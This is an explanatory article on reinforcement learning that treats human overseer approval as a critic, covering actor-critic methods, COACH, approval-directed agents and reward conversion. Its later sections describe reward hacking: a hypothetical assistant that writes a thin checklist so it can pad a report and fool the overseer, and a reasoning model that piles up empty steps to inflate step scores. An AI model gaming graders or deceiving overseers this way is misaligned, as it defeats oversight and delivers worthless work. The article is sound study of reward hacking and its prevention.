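# Overseer approval as a human-supplied value function in actor-critic terms

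## Rewards, value functions and critics

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Many versions add a second learned component, the critic, which estimates how well things will go in the long run, and train the program on those estimates. If a human instead scores every action for its long-run merit, and the program learns only from that score, is this a different method or the same one with a person as the critic?

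The answer depends on what a critic does, and in particular on what keeps it accurate.

### States, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent is in a state, s, which informally means whatever information it has about its surroundings. It takes an action, a, and the environment responds with a single number, the reward r, and a new state, s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, which in general gives each available action a probability. Murphy notes in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that treating the agent's observations as the full state of the world is a simplification, though a common one.

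The aim is a high total of reward over time, not a high reward now. That total is the return, G, and later rewards usually count for less in it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. At γ = 1, delay makes no difference. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call an agent with that objective "myopic". Such an agent does well if its actions affect only the next reward. Otherwise, taking an immediate reward can prevent the agent from getting larger rewards later, which lowers the return.

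### Value functions

Rewards measure what is good immediately, while values measure what is good in the long run. A state may bring almost no reward and still have a high value because rewarding states regularly follow it. The two are easy to confuse, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. Values are also much harder to determine. The environment provides rewards directly, but a value is a prediction of future rewards that the agent has to keep re-estimating from experience.

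Three quantities do most of the work:

- V(s), the value function, is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy π from there.
- Q(s,a), the Q-function, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

V is the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. The advantages in that state therefore average to zero under the same weights, and the agent should take actions with a positive advantage more often.

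A small maze from Sutton and Barto shows how the three fit together. A rat turns left or right at a first junction, comes to a second junction, and turns again into one of two goal boxes. The boxes on the left branch hold rewards of 0 and 4, those on the right branch 2 and 3, and nothing else in the maze brings any reward. Suppose that the rat tosses a coin at the first junction and that γ = 1. The values at the first junction then depend on what the rat does at the second:

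| Behaviour at the second junction | Q(left) | Q(right) | V | Advantage of left | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin again | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Always takes the better box | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The maze is the same in both rows, but turning left is a mistake if the rat will choose at random afterwards and the right move if it will choose well. An action's long-run value therefore depends on the policy that will be followed after it. A human who scores actions for their long-run merit has to assume such a policy, knowingly or not.

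### Which action earned the reward

In the maze, the reward comes after the second turn, but the first turn determines which boxes are within reach. Working out which earlier action led to a late reward is the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is hard because most decision problems take a long time to play out, and feedback comes late and with little sign of what caused it, which makes it hard to tell luck from skill. Their introductory example is an environment where only the first action affects the outcome, and a learner that sees only the final result has no direct way of knowing this.

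One crude remedy is to wait until the end, add up the rewards to get the return, and strengthen every action in proportion to it. The classical algorithm REINFORCE does roughly this. Its updates point in the right direction on average, but it tends to learn slowly because everything else that happened adds noise to the return used to judge each action. After a won game of chess, it strengthens the blunders along with the good moves, and it takes many games to tell them apart.

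Value estimates allow something quicker. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a drive home from work. On leaving the office, the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35. The first estimate was evidently about 10 minutes too low, since 5 + 35 − 30 = 10, and the driver can correct it on the spot, without getting home first. Minutes play the part of rewards here. In general form, the calculation is

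δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and δ is the temporal-difference error. It compares what the agent expected in state s with what it has now received plus what it now expects. If the estimates were exactly right, δ would average zero under the agent's current policy, because the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. That condition is the Bellman equation.

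### Actor and critic

An actor-critic method learns a policy and a value function side by side. The actor is the policy that training is trying to improve, and the critic is the estimate of V against which it trains. In the simplest version, each step of experience goes like this:

1. In state s, the actor picks an action a according to its current probabilities.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′, and the critic computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
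3. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the actor makes a more probable in s. If δ is negative, it makes a less probable. (In symbols, the policy's parameters θ change by α·δ·∇ln π(a|s), where the gradient ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction that raises the probability of a and α is a small step size.)
4. The critic corrects itself, moving V(s) some way towards r + γV(s′).

The third step works because δ is a noisy measurement of the advantage. Averaged over possible next states and rewards, r + γV(s′) equals Q(s,a), so δ averages to Q(s,a) − V(s). This equality requires an accurate V, so a poor critic gives the actor a poor training signal. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses the link between δ and the advantage as the basis for COACH, an algorithm that replaces δ with human feedback.

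In the same maze, a critic starts with a value of zero everywhere and changes a value by half of δ at each correction. On the first run the agent goes left and then right, into the box worth 4. The first turn gives δ = 0 and changes nothing. The second gives δ = 4, so the actor strengthens that turn and the critic raises its value for the left-hand junction to 2. On the second run, turning left at the start gives δ = 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, so the actor strengthens the first turn as well, even though no reward arrived there. Credit has moved back one step, and in a longer maze it would keep moving back with further runs.

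In this arrangement, the critic receives the reward and the actor receives δ instead, as Sutton and Barto note of their neural-network version. The actor's update would work the same way if that number came from another source.

### What corrects the critic

The fourth step ties the procedure to the rewards the agent actually receives. Suppose the critic initially values the right-hand junction at 10, when the best box there holds 3. On the first visit, turning right at the start gives δ = 10, and the actor wrongly strengthens that turn. The agent then opens the box and finds 3, so the error at that point is 3 − 10 = −7, and the critic cuts its estimate to 6.5. On the second visit, the first turn gives only δ = 1.5, and the estimate falls to 4.75 after the agent finds 3 again. On the third visit, the same turn gives δ = −1, and the actor begins to unlearn it.

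The critic's overestimate drew the agent towards the one place where the rewards would expose it, so nobody had to notice the mistake. Rewards also correct the critic when the world changes after learning is complete. Sutton and Barto work through an idealised trial in which a reward always follows a series of cues. Once the critic has learned to predict the reward, its arrival produces no error. If the reward then fails to appear, the error at that moment is negative and as large as the missing reward, and the critic's estimates start to fall.

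This correction reaches only the states that the agent visits, so estimates that are too low can persist for a long time because the actor learns to avoid those states. It also takes time, during which the actor learns from a biased signal, as in the first two visits above. Sutton and Barto consider that bias often worth accepting, since learning from estimates is less noisy and therefore faster than waiting for full returns. Finally, the rewards train the critic to predict *reward* accurately, which is what the designers wanted only if they chose the reward well.

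### Scores from an overseer

The overseer is the person, team or assisted system that scores the agent's actions. Approval, written M(s,a), is the overseer's score for one action in one situation and reflects the action's expected long-run merit. An overseer who knew the maze and trusted the agent to choose well at the second junction could give 4 for turning left at the start and 3 for turning right. These scores are the Q-values from the second row of the table, and the agent could learn the correct first turn from them without ever reaching a box.

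The agent could also learn from the overseer's approval with γ = 0. Myopic training reinforces each action only by its own immediate score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also credits earlier actions for later rewards. Approval-directed agents and MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) both combine overseer approval with myopic training. "Myopic" here describes the learning rule, and the overseer's scores may still reflect judgement as far-sighted as the overseer can manage. Usage varies in the literature. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) applies the word to a trainer's feedback when the trainer reports only the one-step reward and need not think about the future.

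As before, the actor receives a number after each action, and that number makes the action more or less likely. The difference is in step four, where nothing in the training procedure lowers M(s,a) when the box turns out to hold 3. An overseer who wrongly scores the right turn at 10 can therefore still score it at 10 on the hundredth run, unless someone looks at the result and reconsiders the score.

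Training favours whatever raises its signal, whether or not anyone intended it. When an agent gets reward that it does not deserve, this is called reward hacking. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. If the program took a pawn and left its king exposed, that would be single-step reward hacking. It could also play several quiet moves that capture nothing but set up a string of captures in a lost position. This would be multi-step reward hacking, because the moves earn the reward only together. Myopic training still reinforces taking the pawn, but it gives the quiet moves no credit for the captures that follow. It reinforces them only if they score well in their own right, and when the signal is approval, the overseer decides that score.

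## Putting an overseer in the critic's place

In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed an AI agent that estimates, for each action it could take, how highly a human overseer would rate that action after considering it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent chooses actions for their expected outcomes.

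The overseer has to supply the foresight by giving a higher rating to whichever action should have the better consequences. Christiano accepted that this limits the agent. In chess, for example, it plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But he expected mistakes to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will be lacklustre and someone will soon notice, whereas a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and have reason to hide it.

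The ratings also need the right scale. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent is about to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse, the expected rating of driving across is about −9, and the agent takes the detour. Ratings of the second kind work like Q-values, because their average over the agent's uncertainty still measures how good the action is.

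### Predicting approval and training on it

Christiano's description fits two different designs. In the first, an agent contains a model of the overseer's approval and, at every decision, takes the action with the highest predicted score. In the second, the overseer scores some of a policy's actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This policy need not predict the overseer's ratings. Christiano's later, more concrete version used the second design. A learning algorithm proposes each action, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally the system sends the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with the help of automated assistants. Training favours actions that would score well if reviewed.

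The predicting design already existed when Christiano wrote. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. In TAMER, a person watches a program act and presses a button to praise or criticise it. TAMER fits a function ĥ(s,a) to this feedback, H, by reducing the error H − ĥ(s,a), and always takes the action with the highest ĥ. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that this is ordinary value learning with γ = 0. If H replaces the reward and ĥ replaces Q, the temporal-difference error becomes H − ĥ(s,a). In early tests, TAMER learned faster than a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm and needed little feedback, but the conventional algorithm eventually performed better.

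TAMER has no separate actor because it chooses actions directly from the predicted scores. When a policy is trained on approval, the policy is the actor and the overseer can do the critic's job.

### What the actor needs from a critic

Let J be a policy's expected return from the start. Training should move the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. But changing θ affects both what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. The second effect depends on how the environment works, which the agent generally does not know.

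In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the agent does not need to know it. Their policy gradient theorem is

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula contains no term for how d(s) itself changes with θ.

The proof differentiates V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) using the product rule, which gives terms of the form ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) and terms of the form π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a). Because rewards and the environment's dynamics do not depend on θ, ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the average of ∇V(s′) over the possible next states. Expanding ∇V(s′) and the gradients at later states in the same way leaves only terms of the first kind, one for each state the policy may reach, weighted by how likely and how soon the policy gets there.

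The agent can estimate this sum just by acting. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, it can make the following change after each action:

Δθ = α · Q(s,a) · ∇ln π(a|s)

This update uses only the Q-value of the action just taken as its weight. It leaves out the scores of later actions because Q(s,a) already includes the expected later reward.

The weight can also shift by any amount b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give the proof in one line:

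Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ln π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline b(s) therefore changes how noisy the updates are but not their average, and Bista warns against mistaking the baseline for a penalty or an extra reward. Using V(s) as the baseline turns the weight into the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance.

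The rat in the maze can serve as a check. It tosses a coin at the first junction and always picks the better box at the second, so turning left is worth 4 and turning right 3. Let θ be its preference for left. Then ∇ln π is 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn, and a positive update makes left more probable. With α = 1:

| Weight | Left | Right | Update after left | Update after right | Average update |
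|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 4 | 3 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Advantage | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Q-value plus 100 | 104 | 103 | +52 | −51.5 | +0.25 |
| Q-value, right overrated by 2 | 4 | 5 | +2 | −2.5 | −0.25 |

On average, the rat learns the same thing in the first three rows, though the updates in the third vary widely. With advantages, every update is in the right direction. In the last row, only one action gets the extra points, and the rat learns the wrong turn.

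An overseer can be generous in some situations and severe in others without doing lasting harm, as long as the generosity or severity applies equally to every action in a given situation. Sutton and colleagues make the same point about learned critics, whose estimates have to get the relative value of the actions right within each state, but not the absolute level.

### Human feedback as the weight

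MacGlashan and colleagues took the next step and put a human's feedback, f, where the Q-value was:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ln π(a|s)

If the overseer's feedback f equals Q(s,a) or the advantage on average, training follows the ordinary policy gradient and converges to a local optimum of the expected return. The program needs no learned critic and never receives a reward. Because the feedback only has to be right on average, an erratic overseer slows learning but doesn't misdirect it.

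Schulman and colleagues explain why bias in a critic is worse than noise. More data averages noise out, but a biased critic may lead to a policy that is not a local optimum even with unlimited data. The mathematics is the same if a human overseer supplies the biased value.

The actor's update is no more far-sighted in ordinary actor-critic training than in approval training. Both methods adjust each action by a single number attached to that action, which is the temporal-difference error δ in actor-critic training and the overseer's approval in approval training. A reward that arrives ten steps later affects the action only if the critic has learned to predict it or, under approval training, if the overseer expects it. The two methods must therefore differ in how the number is produced and in what happens when it is wrong.

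Schulman and colleagues' method has a setting, λ, for how far the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the estimate is δ, which contains one actual reward and leaves the rest to the critic. At λ = 1 it uses all the actual rewards until the end and subtracts V(s) only as a baseline, so the critic's errors no longer bias the result. Designers who distrust their critic can move λ towards 1 and accept more noise. Approval given in advance contains no actual reward and has no comparable setting.

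### COACH and late feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues named their algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. They preferred advantages to Q-values as a model of feedback because advantages reproduce three useful training strategies. In these strategies, trainers praise a good action less once it has become routine, react more strongly to bigger improvements and lapses, and praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it once the learner can do better.

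Suppose three actions in some state have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1, and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 3, so the middle action's advantage falls to about −1 and the best action's falls from about +2 to almost zero. To compute advantages exactly, the overseer would have to read the policy directly from inside the agent, but in practice people estimate the policy by watching the agent.

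People also respond late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, and they do not comment on every step. The real-time version of COACH therefore applies each score to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent ∇ln π terms that gives older terms less weight. Each score multiplies the whole trace, so praising the agent once makes its last several actions more likely.

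That seems to undo the locality of the update, because earlier actions now receive credit for later scores. Shah and colleagues showed when this is harmless. In their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), the trace does not fade at all during an episode. At each step t the algorithm makes two changes:

e ← e + ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

Every score thus goes to every action so far. If the scores are advantages, the total weight on the action at step t, apart from the common factor γᵗ, is

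A(sₜ,aₜ) + γA(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) + γ²A(sₜ₊₂,aₜ₊₂) + …

Advantages average to zero in every state under the agent's own policy, so the expected advantage is zero at the next step and every step after it. On average, only the first term is left, which is the weight the policy gradient requires.

If the rat tosses a coin at both junctions, turning left at the start has an advantage of −0.25, and the two boxes at the left-hand junction have advantages of −2 and +2. The total for the first turn is therefore −2.25 or +1.75, equally often, which averages to the correct −0.25. These totals also equal the contents of the two boxes, 0 and 4, minus the 2.25 that the rat could expect at the start. Including the later scores adds the noise of waiting for the outcome, but no bias.

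The cancellation occurs only with advantages measured against the agent's current policy. Adding up Q-values would instead count the same later rewards several times, which is a problem for anyone who wants to feed approval into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH also converges under two other kinds of feedback. If people report only the one-step reward, the trace sums these rewards into returns, much as REINFORCE does. If they give 1 for the action they would have chosen and 0 for any other, the agent converges on their intended policy. The original COACH can fail in both cases because it leaves out the factor γᵗ and behaves as if γ were 1. In one small example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH with one-step reward feedback learns to go left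 whatever γ is. Under advantage feedback, the original COACH should converge as well. All these proofs assume that people apply one scoring scheme consistently, and the proofs guarantee convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point.

### What people's scores measure

MacGlashan and colleagues partly tested whether people do give advantages by having them train a virtual dog. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

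The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), avoided them by a detour ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"), depending on the group. Participants also knew from the start which kind of dog they had. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the scores for its first step:

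| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People in the "bad" group, who had seen worse behavior, mildly praised the same step from the same square that everyone else mildly punished. A fixed score for each action cannot produce this pattern. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly from each other.

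The study gives good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's recent behaviour, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. For a dog that always takes the detour, the first step of the detour has an advantage of zero, yet people who had watched that dog clearly punished that step. People who had seen the shortest route should have punished it more harshly, but if anything they were milder. Participants knew that a faster route existed, and some may have scored the dog against that route instead of its past behaviour.

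Work on a different form of feedback supports this suspicion. In many systems people choose between two short clips of behaviour instead of scoring actions, and designers usually assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead prefer the clip whose actions are closer to the best possible ones. In their example, each step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so each clip's total reward is −2. One clip shows optimal moves, and the other shows moves that leave the agent 4 points worse off than it could have been. Most people would presumably prefer the first. Knox and others had found in 2022 that this model also fits a real set of human preferences better than the reward-based one.

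Both lines of evidence suggest that people judge long-run merit, as approval training requires. But the standard of comparison is the learner's current behaviour in COACH and the best possible behaviour in Knox and colleagues' model.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. A person gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

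Three of the behaviours were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it. The other two also involved a cylinder and built on earlier lessons. For example, to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it there. The trainer then gave feedback of +4, which reinforced a long stretch of preceding actions. Afterwards the robot found the cylinder without the ball.

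With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither composite one, and it tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's treatment of feedback as a fixed score, and they built a case that reliably triggered it. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay put near the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but it drove off after they gave it a single reward for staying.

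Suppose the rapid rewards had raised the estimated value of staying to 10, while the estimate for moving forward was 5. TAMER treats one further reward of 1 as a measurement of what staying is worth and lowers its estimate, possibly below 5. COACH instead multiplies the gradient by +1, so any praise for staying makes staying more probable.

The study is limited as a comparison of algorithms because it was a qualitative demonstration and the trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, knew what feedback COACH could use. The trainer also tapered off praise as behaviours improved, for both algorithms, although TAMER assumes steady scores. In Shah and colleagues' later tests on a ten-by-ten grid, TAMER did well when feedback was 1 for the right action and 0 for all others. It faltered when feedback was the one-step reward and had difficulty with advantages. An algorithm apparently fails when people's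 scores don't mean what it assumes, and the robot study is best read as one example of this.

### From COACH to model critics

With COACH, the TurtleBot's policy was a simple function of hand-built image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks with Deep COACH, which learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. The agent learned two tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Early feedback was mostly criticism, and it tapered off as the agent improved. This pattern fits the advantage model, although both trainers were again co-authors.

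The demonstration also departs from the theory. The proofs assume that the agent picks actions at random according to its policy. Deep COACH, like COACH before it, always takes the most probable action, because people find a randomly varying agent hard to judge. Deep COACH also stores feedback and learns from it repeatedly. It corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take each action, but the stored feedback is still a judgement of an earlier policy.

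Later projects had to handle feedback from people who had not designed the algorithm. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adapts the method to noisy feedback and still treats each +1 or −1 as an estimate of the advantage. *GUIDE* (2024) adds a model that learns to imitate the person's feedback, so training can continue after the person leaves. This restores a learned critic, but it predicts the person's scores instead of rewards.

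*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined live feedback from 50 people across three games and found that they gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour within a single run. Advantage-like scores should drift as an agent improves, but an agent rarely changes much within one run, so inconsistency is the more likely explanation. Such noise slows learning, and it also biases learning if people's errors favour particular actions.

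It is also unclear how well people can follow the policy they are supposed to judge. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether users can tell if their feedback has improved an agent, and notes that researchers have studied this less than how agents learn from people.

The most widely used relative of these methods is the training of chatbots on human preferences. People compare replies, a model learns to score replies from these comparisons, and developers train the chatbot on the scores. This combines Christiano's two designs, since one network predicts approval and another learns from the predictions. Knox and colleagues observe that the systems they reviewed, including ChatGPT, give a reply no credit for how the conversation goes afterwards, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns. This would be an odd and unjustified choice if the score were a reward, but they argue that the score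 is an advantage, in which case choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. Within a reply, which the chatbot produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, credit for the final score does reach the earlier tokens.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the lesson of COACH beyond human feedback, arguing that any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

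In *MIMESIS* (2026), a system for training conversational agents, both the user and the critic are models. A simulated user reads the agent's reply and produces thoughts and a reaction, which the system uses to write a short coaching note. A copy of the agent then reads the conversation and the note and evaluates the reply token by token, and training moves the agent towards the copy's judgement. The agent never sees the notes when it is in use.

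The critic evaluates each token separately, as an overseer evaluates each action under approval training. But it does so after the user reacts, so it has information that an overseer who scores in advance would lack. The system also still trains the agent on an ordinary task reward and adds the critic's signal with an adjustable weight.

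## Converting approval into reward, and where the two come apart

Like a Q-value, an approval score already includes the later rewards the overseer expects, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that added up the scores would count those rewards several times.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that a simple formula avoids this. For any approval function M, developers can define the reward

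R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the last term drops out when the task ends. M is then the optimal Q-function of R, meaning that M(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that maximises the long-run total of R will therefore choose the actions that the overseer scores highest.

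The optimal Q-function, Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation for an agent that always picks the best next action. With E for the average over possible next states, the equation and the result of putting M in place of Q* are:

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

E[M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′) + γ max M(s′,a′)] = M(s,a)

So M satisfies the equation, and we now show that it is the only solution. If two functions both satisfied it, the largest gap between them would be at most γ times itself, because the right-hand side multiplies differences between next-state values by γ. If γ is below 1, the gap must be zero.

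Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses the same construction to study why tiny changes in reward can abruptly change a language model's behaviour. Xu picks the Q-function first and then works out which reward produces it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses a closely related formula, r = Q − γV, to infer the reward behind demonstrated behaviour.

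The proof assumes M is fixed. If people's scores depend on the learner's current performance, as the COACH experiments suggest, the converted reward has to change with those scores.

### A checklist and a report

Suppose an assistant must write a report, but first writes the checklist a grader will use to score it. With a full checklist, finishing the report scores 1. With a thin one, finishing it honestly scores 0.5, while padding it with worthless text scores 3. Writing the checklist itself scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

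The overseer approves the full checklist at 0.9 and the thin one at 0.45. These are the discounted scores for finishing honestly, because the overseer does not foresee the padding. When the padding comes, however, it fools the overseer too, who approves it at 3. For each action, the possible training signals are:

| Action | Outcome reward | Approval | Converted reward | Shifted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
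| Write a thin checklist | 0 | 0.45 | −2.25 | −0.45 |
| Write a full checklist | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad, after a thin checklist | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Finish honestly, after a thin checklist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Finish, after a full checklist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shifted approval is the overseer's score minus the highest score available in the same situation, so the best action always gets zero.

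All of these signals favour padding once there is a thin checklist. The trainings differ in whether the assistant learns to write a thin checklist in the first place:

| Training | Thin | Full | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, summed over time | 2.7 | 0.9 | Thin |
| Approval, myopic | 0.45 | 0.9 | Full |
| Approval, summed over time | 3.15 | 1.8 | Thin |
| Converted reward, summed over time | 0.45 | 0.9 | Full |
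| Shifted approval, summed over time | −0.45 | 0 | Full |

With outcome reward, choosing the thin checklist is multi-step reward hacking. The checklist gives no immediate reward but makes a score of 3 available one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 after discounting.

Myopic training compares 0.45 with 0.9 and nothing else. The approval of 3 reinforces padding, but no credit for it reaches the checklist.

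Summing the raw approval brings the problem back. The thin checklist gets 0.45 plus 2.7 for the padding, or 3.15 in total. The full checklist gets 0.9 plus another 0.9 for finishing, or 1.8 in total, although the overseer's first 0.9 was already a forecast of that finish.

Ngo's converted reward also sums over time, but it subtracts the inflated score in advance. Writing the thin checklist gives 0.45 − 2.7 = −2.25, and padding then adds 2.7, for a total of 0.45. The assistant can still get the 3, but it gains nothing by setting up the chance to do so.

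With shifted approval, the padding earns zero because it is the highest-scoring action in its situation. The thin checklist still has a penalty of 0.45, and later scores cannot offset it.

### Where an ordinary critic would disagree

In the first table, the converted reward differs from the outcome reward only for the thin checklist. The size of this difference is a temporal-difference error. If r is the outcome reward, then

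r − R(s,a,s′) = r + γ max M(s′,a′) − M(s,a)

and the right-hand side is the error that an ordinary critic would compute if it started out with the overseer's scores. For the full checklist it is 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and for the thin one it is 0 + 2.7 − 0.45 = 2.25.

Scores are Bellman-consistent with a reward if they satisfy the Bellman equation for it. The conversion formula makes any approval function consistent with its own converted reward. The overseer's scores in the example are not consistent with the outcome reward, and in this case approval training and actor-critic training differ.

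An ordinary critic would correct the inconsistency. If it corrected half of the error each time, its estimate for the thin checklist would rise from 0.45 to 1.575 at the first correction, already above the 0.9 for the full one, and eventually settle at 2.7. The actor would learn to write thin checklists. A human critic can keep scoring the thin checklist at 0.45 and the padding at 3 indefinitely, because nothing in the training procedure compares the two scores.

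This kind of correction helped in the maze, where it lowered the critic's excessive estimate for the right-hand junction, but it does harm here because the reward behind it is wrong. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose that a short checklist had instead freed the assistant to write an unusually good report, truly worth 3. Every number in both tables would stay the same, but outcome reward would now reinforce the right choice, and myopic approval would lead to a report worth a third as much. The inconsistency helps only if the overseer's forecast of 0.45 is a better judgement than the later 3.

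The converted reward also requires developers to know the highest approval that any next action could get, which is how they arrive at −2.25 for the thin checklist. Ngo acknowledged that this is hard when there are too many actions to check, though he expected a near-equivalent reward to be achievable in practice. If the developers' search finds only the honest finish, the thin checklist gets 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and an assistant that later discovers padding gets the full 2.7, as it would with outcome reward.

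Subtracting the approval of the action that the agent actually takes next avoids the search. The later scores then cancel along any path:

(M₁ − γM₂) + γ(M₂ − γM₃) + γ²M₃ = M₁

Each action's return is just its own approval, so this is myopic training by a roundabout route.

### What happens when scores add up

Developers of mathematical reasoning models have run into the same problem. They often use a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a written solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) describes training such models on automatic labels that marked a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. The score therefore indicates whether the solution can still succeed, which makes it more like a value than a reward.

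They then added each step's score to a reward for the correct final answer. The language model learned to keep adding unnecessary steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji, which still received small positive scores. Each step can score at most 1, but the total return reached 146.

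Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Their "Delta" method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, which is the cancellation above with γ = 1. Their "Clip" method lowers all scores by a threshold and caps them at zero, so that a good step costs nothing but earns nothing either. This resembles shifted approval, except that the threshold is the same in every situation. For a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was:

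| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90 |
| Correct final answer | 30.58 |
| Correct final answer + raw step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct final answer + Clip | 30.30 |
| Correct final answer + Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct final answer + both | 31.44 |

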